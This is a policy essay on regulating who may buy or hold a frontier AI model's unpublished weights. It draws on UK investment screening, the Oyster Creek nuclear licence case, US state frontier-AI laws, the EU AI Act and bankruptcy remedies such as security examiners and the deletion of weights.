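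After the NRC approves an owner, its inspectors check that the owner carries out the duties that come with the licence, including the armed protection of the site. These duties continue after a reactor shuts down because the spent fuel remains dangerous.

### Holtec and the Oyster Creek plant

Oyster Creek in New Jersey was one of the oldest nuclear plants in the United States when it closed in 2018. Its owner, Exelon, agreed to sell it to Holtec, which made storage casks for spent fuel and planned to dismantle the plant. The companies applied for the transfer in August 2018. The NRC approved it in June 2019, and the companies completed the sale that July.

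The company that took over the work, Holtec Decommissioning International, was new and, like Smirks and Pangs, had no long record of its own. But the NRC could examine more than the name of its parent, including the experience of the group and its managers, the plans for the site and the money available for the work.

In December 2021 the NRC proposed fining Holtec $150,000 for apparent security violations at Oyster Creek. NRC (2021) gave no details because they were sensitive, but said that the plant's overall security programme remained effective and that Holtec had taken steps to fix the problems.

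A second case became public in January 2022. The employee who looked after weapons for Oyster Creek's armed guards, a security superintendent according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Former Nuclear Plant's Owner Fined for 2nd Security Lapse*, had deliberately failed to carry out the annual weapons inspections properly and had falsified the records. After mediation, Holtec agreed to make a series of corrections and pay a $50,000 fine, down from the usual $150,000. The NRC expected the corrections to improve security beyond Oyster Creek and planned to confirm them at its next inspections. Holtec later told the regulator that it had reviewed how it maintains weapons and records the work, according to Exchange Monitor's *All safety issues resolved at Oyster Creek, Holtec tells NRC*.

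So an owner can pass a test of competence and still break the rules within about two years. The NRC could hardly have predicted from an application that one employee would falsify records. The case does not prove that Holtec was a bad choice, because the fines were small, nobody attacked the plant, and one site cannot show whether new owners break the rules more often than old ones.

The case is stronger evidence for inspections after a sale than against reviews of the buyer. The NRC found the violations because its authority over Holtec continued after the sale, and it could demand corrections without first proving harm. If it had checked Holtec only once, in 2019, the rifles might have gone without proper inspections for much longer.

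### What an AI review could take from each system

| | UK investment act | US nuclear licence transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Are domestic buyers covered? | Yes | Yes |
| When is approval compulsory? | For control of companies in 17 areas | For every transfer of a licence |
| Can someone buy the assets without approval? | Yes, unless officials call in the deal | No, the new owner of the plant needs the licence |
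| What must the buyer show? | No fixed standard; officials assess the risk to national security | Technical and financial qualification |
| Are there limits on foreign buyers? | No general bar, but officials consider ties to hostile states | Yes, with exceptions for most allied countries |
| Do duties continue after the sale? | Only if an order imposes them | Yes, with regular inspections |

The nuclear system is stronger in almost every respect, but it would be much harder to copy. A nuclear plant cannot change hands without a licence because nobody can run one without a licence. AI developers in the United States and the UK need no licence to hold model weights, so regulators have no licence transfer to refuse. Governments would first have to license developers, which would affect every owner, including those that never sell.

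The UK could close much of its gap with smaller changes. It could make notification compulsory for sales of a frontier model's unpublished weights, even when the buyer buys nothing else, and publish the minimum security it expects of the buyer. It could also require the buyer in every approved sale to report thefts and accept inspections. The United States would need a new law to do the same.

Even the nuclear rules would not fit model weights perfectly, because the seller may still have the files. A review of an AI company's sale would also have to establish who keeps a copy.

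### Objections and replies

Reviewing every buyer costs money, including for companies that pose no danger. In *Key outcomes of the government's response* (2026), the law firm Reed Smith says it told the government that most businesses need professional advice just to find out whether the UK rules apply to them. Reed Smith sells such advice, so it has an interest in saying this, but the figures support the concern that reviews burden harmless companies. Only five of the 1,220 notified deals that officials reviewed in 2025-26 ended in a final order.

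Most of that burden comes from the breadth of the 17 areas. Defence alone accounted for 58 per cent of notifications, many of them from minor suppliers. A rule limited to the weights of frontier models would produce far fewer filings. Some respondents proposed to the UK government a threshold based on computing power, which would let most AI companies see at once that the rule did not apply to them. But officials would have to revise the threshold often, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing.

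Delay could do more harm than the paperwork. In 2025-26, the UK took a median of 122 working days, or nearly six months, from notification to final order, more than twice as long as Character.AI allowed for its whole bankruptcy sale. Harmless deals go faster, and about 96 per cent of notified deals cleared without a call-in. But even these can take about eight weeks, because officials now take an average of 11 working days to accept a compulsory notification and can then use up to another 30. A company running out of cash might lose its security staff while the government was still assessing whether the buyer would employ enough people in those roles.

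Officials could avoid some of this delay by assessing bidders during the auction, or by approving a temporary arrangement in which the weights stay on their current servers under the existing team. A distressed company could use the buyer's deposit to pay that team. If a company collapsed overnight, these measures would not help, and a government might have to pay for the security itself for a few weeks, which would cost little compared with developing a frontier model.

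The power to judge domestic buyers is also easier to abuse than the power to judge foreign ones. A minister who wanted a political ally to win an auction could find fault with a rival's security and keep the reasons secret. The UK government promises to use its powers only for national security, but that promise is weak protection when the standard is vague and a politician makes the decision. The NRC is less open to such abuse because it is a commission that applies published qualifications and must explain its decisions. It can still withhold sensitive details, as it did with the first Oyster Creek fine.

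A published standard, independent assessors and a right of appeal would limit abuse in AI reviews too, but would not rule it out. Some evidence about a buyer's security weaknesses would have to stay secret because publishing it would help hackers, and a court is a less reliable check on a minister when it cannot test evidence in the open. This is a good reason to give officials a short list of requirements rather than a general power to decide who deserves to own an AI company.

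Governments may not have enough people who can judge whether a buyer meets the requirements. The NRC has decades of experience with nuclear plants and recovers most of its costs through fees on the industry. AI security is a newer field. Developers compete with governments for specialists and can usually pay them more.

The shortage matters less if officials look only for obvious weaknesses, as in the rough check that critics of CFIUS propose. Outside specialists could test the buyer's systems. The buyer would pay for the tests, but the government would choose the testers so that they had no reason to please the buyer. It would still be difficult to judge whether the systems could withstand the best state hackers, and officials should not present their approval as proof that they could.

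Another difficulty is that a buyer might have to meet a standard that the seller never met. If a developer with mediocre security may keep its weights indefinitely, it seems odd to block a buyer with slightly better security. Reviewers could avoid this by asking whether the sale would make the weights less secure. But a bankrupt seller may have almost no security left, so a buyer could improve on it and still be unfit to hold the weights. For distressed sales, at least, a fixed minimum standard makes more sense than a comparison with the seller.

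A fixed minimum would favour large companies. Google or Microsoft could meet it with their existing staff, while a new bidder would have to build a security team before it owned anything to protect. An auction with fewer bidders would bring in less for creditors, and more frontier models could end up with the companies that already dominate cloud computing.

Officials could reduce this advantage by judging the plan for the acquired company instead of the buyer's size. A small buyer could promise, much as in the Manx Telecom order, to keep a security group inside the developer, with its own head and a protected budget, and to leave the weights on a cloud company's servers. Some bidders would still drop out because they could not afford these measures, but the rule is meant to exclude buyers who want to own a frontier model without paying to protect it.

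## Frontier AI laws and the buyer of a finished model

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights. The laws apply to both American and foreign companies, so they could cover the domestic buyers that CFIUS cannot review. But all three define a developer as whoever trained the model, so a company that buys finished weights may have no duty to protect them.

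California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though the main security duties in SB 315 don't start until 2028.

### Who counts as a developer

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or single calculations. About 30,000 chips, each performing a million billion calculations a second, would need more than five weeks to do that many.

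The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies this definition, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses a slightly different one. None of the definitions mentions a person who buys or stores a model that somebody else trained.

The duty to publish security practices applies only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same owner. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a start-up could raise billions, train a frontier model and have no such duty until revenue passed that threshold.

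### Two buyers under the state laws

Suppose a small developer has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations. A large technology company that trains its own frontier models wants to acquire it, and so does a newly formed fund vehicle like the one that won Character.AI's auction.

| Buyer | Buys the company's shares | Buys only the weights and code |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology company | The developer's duties continue and become stricter | The buyer's own duties probably extend to the new weights |
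| New fund vehicle | The developer's duties continue; the stricter ones apply if the group's revenue exceeds $500 million | Probably no duty |

In a share sale, the company that trained the model continues to exist and is still a frontier developer. If the technology company buys the shares, it becomes the developer's affiliate, and their combined revenue makes the small developer a large one. A purchase by the fund vehicle may have the same effect if the people behind it control other big businesses. A small venture fund would probably leave the developer below the revenue threshold.

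In an asset sale, the technology company must already have a security framework for its own frontier models, and that framework would presumably cover a model it bought. The fund vehicle has trained no models, so its revenue does not matter. The same would be true of a retailer with $100 billion in sales that had never trained a frontier model.

A buyer might become a developer by training the model further. All three laws count both the original training and later changes towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. But the definitions in California and New York also refer to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". Adapting a finished model usually takes a small fraction of the original computing power, so a buyer could argue that it had not used enough to count as a developer.

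There are good reasons to define developers this way. Whoever trained a model usually knows the most about its dangers, and the main purpose of the laws is to make developers disclose those dangers when they release something new. A duty on everyone who holds a copy could cover cloud companies and ordinary customers. The gap is limited because the duties continue after a share sale. It matters most in bankruptcy, where asset sales are common.

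### The clause that New York dropped

The New York State Assembly's *A. 6453*, the RAISE Act as introduced in 2025, included a rule for buyers of frontier models. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a model and kept none of them, the recipient would become "the large developer" and take on all the duties in the bill.

Those duties were stricter than the ones New York finally adopted. Before using or releasing a frontier model, a large developer would have needed reasonable protections against unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors". It would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. These requirements would have applied to a newly formed buyer even if it had no revenue and had never trained a model.

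Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version of the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced the whole article with one modelled on California's law, and the new text omits the clause on buyers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a related change, from a test based on computing to one based on revenue. The clause may have disappeared simply because California's law had nothing like it.

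Under the clause, a seller that kept any right to the model, even a licence to use it in one product, would have remained the responsible developer although the buyer held the files. If the seller gave up every right, the duties would have moved to the buyer, even if the seller still had copies in its backups. A better version would have made both companies responsible until the seller had deleted its copies.

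### Notice of a sale

The amended RAISE Act still mentions changes of ownership. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". Illinois has the same rule, but requires renewal every year.

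The statement names the developer, its offices, its contacts and its main owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is a private company, the statement must list everyone who holds at least 5 per cent or has done so in the past five years. Officials would learn who owns a buyer like Character.AI's without going to court. But they would have no power to stop the sale, and the statement's required items include nothing about security.

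It is unclear whether anyone has to file after an asset sale to a fund vehicle, because the seller no longer runs the model and the buyer is not a frontier developer. Both laws set a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a required statement. That wording could be read to include the buyer, but neither law defines "large frontier model", and the duty to file belongs to large frontier developers.

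New York could improve this without new legislation. The office decides what information the statement must contain and can make rules to implement the act. It could ask developers where the weights will be after a sale and who will guard them. The Department of Financial Services already enforces detailed cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers, so it has staff who could judge the answers. The office probably could not extend the duty to buyers the act does not cover.

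### Models below the training threshold

These laws may not require even the company that trained a model to protect it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models had usually been too high.

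*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the figure includes the later stages of training. The state laws count those stages too. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold. If one of them does, Anthropic is a frontier developer, but the required framework covers only its frontier models. Anthropic could sell the weights of a smaller Claude model to anyone in the United States, and none of the three laws would require Anthropic or the buyer to secure them.

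Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Kaplan's correction suggests that such forecasts may be too high if they rely on public estimates. Outsiders would have trouble checking, because the reports developers must publish with a new model need not state how much computing it took. New York's original bill would have required developers to report the cost of their computing to the attorney general every year.

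Any threshold based on computing power needs regular revision. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. When reviewing a sale, officials could instead use the model's results on tests of hacking or biological knowledge, because the model already exists and can be tested.

### What the laws require for security

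A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that includes its practices for securing "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers. None of the laws sets a minimum level of protection, so a developer could comply by promising and providing security at SL1, which is enough to stop amateurs.

The word "unreleased" is also ambiguous. It could cover any weights the developer has not published for download, including those behind most commercial chatbots. Or it could cover only the weights of models that have not yet launched, so a model would lose this protection once customers could use it online. The first reading fits the purpose of the laws better, because a closed model's weights are still worth stealing after launch.

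A new owner can lower the standard in a developer's framework without anyone's permission. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A buyer who wanted to dismiss half of the security team could therefore rewrite the framework first and justify the change publicly up to 30 days later.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but theft of a frontier model's weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to tell the state. New York's original bill would have required developers to report any theft that demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm.

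Illinois goes furthest in checking what companies do. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after that has 90 days to comply. The auditor must be competent, have no financial interest in the developer and be given access to unredacted documents. The Illinois House passed the bill by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

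An audit could reveal that a new owner had cut security, because the auditor must assess internal controls and the authority of the senior staff in charge. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer meets the law and follows its own framework. If the framework requires little, a company with weak security could pass.

The penalties are small compared with what the largest companies earn. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

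### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act comes closer to setting a standard. Its stricter rules for general-purpose models start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold (DLA Piper, 2025), so they would apply to many models that the state laws do not cover. The provider of such a model must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and the equipment it runs on. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

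"Adequate" is vague, but a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 is more specific. Companies that sign it must set a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, which roughly corresponds to SL3. They should also encrypt unreleased weights, limit who can reach them and keep a record of every device that stores a copy. In a sale, the buyer could use that record to check which copies the seller still had to delete.

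Signatories must report serious security breaches, including theft of weights, within five days of learning of them, even if nobody has been hurt. Their duty to protect a model lasts until they publish the weights or securely delete them. The code makes an exception for models less capable than one anyone can download, which would probably have covered much of what Character.AI was selling.

It is less clear who has these duties after a sale. The act defines a provider as someone who develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. In a share sale, the developer remains the provider. A company that buys only the weights has not developed the model. If it offered the model to European customers under its own name, the Commission would have good reason to treat it as the provider, but the buyer could object that it does not fit the definition.

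The act is more explicit about high-risk AI systems. A company that puts its own name on one already on the market becomes its provider. Under Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. A buyer who changed nothing would be far below that threshold.

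A buyer could also keep the weights on an American server and never offer the model in Europe. The EU would then have little authority over the buyer, however badly the buyer protected the files. A buyer that counted as a provider could decline to sign the code, but it would have to show the Commission some other way of meeting the act's requirements.

### The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models

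When the US government became alarmed about particular models, it used export controls instead. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only days earlier, and officials had learned that users could get round its safeguards. According to HSF Kramer, the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

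*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the directive required a licence before any foreign person could use the models, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The department allowed some vetted users back to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

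Like a CFIUS review, the directive was based on nationality. An American who meant harm and was good at getting round safeguards would not have needed a licence. The directive also made no distinction between allies and rivals. Legion, a legal technology company, sued because its Canadian teams had lost access.

Insurance Journal reported that the US government was also worried about theft of model weights. A ban on foreign customers does little to prevent that, because hackers can steal weights without being customers. The directive also would not have stopped Anthropic from selling the weights to an American company with poor security. The buyer would presumably have needed licences for its foreign engineers, but its American staff could have stored the weights on an office network.

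The government had a practical reason to act this way. Export control law gives the Commerce Department power over what foreigners receive, and officials could use it within hours without asking Congress. The department has no similar power to impose security standards on a domestic owner. The episode suggests that the government can move quickly when it considers a model dangerous, but its fastest tool does not address a careless American buyer.

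### Whether the federal testing framework could cover a sale

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before a release, mainly so officials can examine a model's hacking abilities. The order expressly does not make any licence or approval compulsory.

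The government had still not published the framework in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) says it was unclear which models the framework covered. The framework could therefore include a section on changes of ownership, but the public description makes that seem unlikely, because the review starts when a developer plans to release a model. A company that buys an existing model and keeps running it has nothing new to submit.

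The framework could still affect a sale indirectly. A developer's agreement with the government might require it to report a change of owner or get the buyer to accept the same terms. The buyer might also need government goodwill for its next release. After what happened to Anthropic, HSF Kramer doubts that the framework is really voluntary. The pressure to cooperate would be weaker on a fund that planned to run an old model for a few years and then sell it.

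Officials will at least learn from the test results which models are dangerous enough to need protection. If Congress required a security review for sales, these results could help determine which sales it should cover. Officials would also need evidence about the buyer, because testing a model's hacking abilities doesn't measure the security of the network where it will be stored.

### A duty that follows the weights

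Lawmakers could close the gap by making whoever holds a frontier model's unpublished weights responsible for securing them. New York's abandoned clause is a starting point. A stronger version would set a minimum security standard, require a report of every suspected theft and apply to anyone who can copy the weights. It would bind a fund vehicle, a lender or a bankruptcy trustee from the day it gained control of the weights. A bankruptcy buyer could not easily escape the duty by taking the assets free of old claims, because the duty would arise from the buyer's own possession of the weights.

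The definition would be hard to write. Amazon, Google and Microsoft store weights for other companies and would need duties that fit what they control. Someone who downloads a published model should have no duties. The law would also have to cover a holder that keeps the weights private. The RAISE Act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it would not cover a buyer who only stored the weights in Texas. A federal law would avoid that problem.

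A fine also does little to deter a company with few assets, and no fine would recover stolen weights. If thieves stole the weights from a fund vehicle that owned nothing else, the vehicle could go bankrupt and leave its investors unharmed. New York's original bill addressed this by requiring courts to make affiliated companies share liability if they had deliberately and unreasonably structured their business to avoid it.

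### Consent before a transfer

The government could check the buyer before the sale, as it does when a nuclear plant's licence is transferred. A frontier model's owner would need an agency's consent to sell the weights, and the agency would refuse if the buyer could not meet the minimum standard. This would keep an unfit buyer from receiving the weights, which a duty that begins at closing would not do.

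However, companies can give others much of what a sale provides without selling anything, as Character.AI did when it licensed its technology to Google. A developer could also grant an exclusive licence or hand over the passwords to a cloud account. A consent rule would therefore have to cover any deal that lets a new person copy the weights, including some routine arrangements with cloud suppliers, which the agency could approve in advance.

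Refusing a buyer creates a harder problem if the seller is bankrupt. A healthy seller can keep the weights and look for another buyer, but a bankrupt one may be losing its last engineers, and the weights could be less safe with it than with the buyer the agency rejected. The agency would need the power to impose a temporary custodian and the money to pay for one.

A state would have trouble running such a system alone. Bankruptcy sales take place in federal courts, and a state that vetoed one would probably face a lawsuit from creditors. A state could more safely require notice before a sale closes. New York and Illinois already require a new disclosure statement when a model changes owner, and a legislature could move the deadline to 30 days before the sale and make the buyer file as well. State officials could then warn the court or a federal agency. They could not block the sale, but filing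 early would be only a small burden on the parties.

### A security examiner in bankruptcy

Congress could require bankruptcy courts to appoint a security examiner when the estate includes a frontier model. The privacy ombudsman in Character.AI's case is one precedent, but the ombudsman for patients when a hospital or nursing home files for bankruptcy is a better fit. The court normally appoints this ombudsman within 30 days to monitor patient care. The ombudsman reports at least every 60 days and must tell the judge promptly if care is getting much worse.

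An examiner with a similar task would start work before there was a buyer. The examiner could count the copies of the weights, check that qualified staff were still on duty and ask the judge to set aside money for their pay. Later, the examiner could test each bidder's plans and make sure that no bidder received the weights just to inspect them. This would protect the weights in the weeks before the sale closed, which a review of the buyer cannot do.

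The estate would have to pay for the examiner, which would leave less for creditors, though they would also lose money if a leak occurred before the sale closed. Parts of the examiner's reports would have to stay secret because thieves could use a list of weaknesses. The examiner would also need vetting, since one more person would know about the systems.

This remedy would not cover a lender that seized the weights without going to court, or a struggling company that sold them before it filed for bankruptcy. It would also end with the case, so the judge's order or another law would have to require the buyer to keep the weights secure.

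### Deletion if no fit buyer appears

Sometimes no acceptable buyer will come forward. A bankruptcy trustee can currently abandon property that is worth little to the estate or costs too much to keep. If that property is a set of model weights, they may stay on a server until the hosting company wipes it over unpaid bills. Nobody is required to make sure that the server is wiped or that no other copies exist.

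The Supreme Court has limited a bankruptcy trustee's power to abandon dangerous property. In 1986, in a case about contaminated waste oil, it ruled that a trustee could not abandon a site in violation of state laws meant to protect the public from identified hazards. If a state required holders of frontier model weights to secure them, a court might apply the same reasoning, although a file that someone might steal is a less immediate hazard than leaking oil.

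Congress could go further and order the deletion of weights that no fit buyer wants. The threat alone would change how creditors behave. Suppose a careless bidder offers $300 million and a secure one offers $200 million. Creditors would normally prefer the first offer, but they would accept the second if the law ruled out the careless bidder and required unsold weights to be deleted. If there were only one secure bidder, however, it could offer $10 million, knowing that creditors would otherwise get nothing for the weights. The largest technology companies would probably benefit.

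Creditors could also argue that the government had destroyed their property and must compensate them. For a model that cost billions to develop, even a weak claim would be expensive to fight. Customers who relied on the model would also lose access to it, perhaps at short notice.

Deletion is also hard to prove. Destroying the encryption keys makes every encrypted copy useless, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and engineers may have made unencrypted copies for testing. An examiner who had tracked the copies from the start of the case could give a judge some confidence that the estate had none left.

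A government could avoid destroying a useful model by taking custody of the weights. Storing a few encrypted drives in a guarded building would cost very little. A fit buyer might appear a year later, but by then the model would have lost much of its commercial value, and the government would own a capable AI model it had not paid to develop. Some people would trust the government with the weights less than they would trust a careless company, so a law allowing custody would need to forbid officials to run the model.
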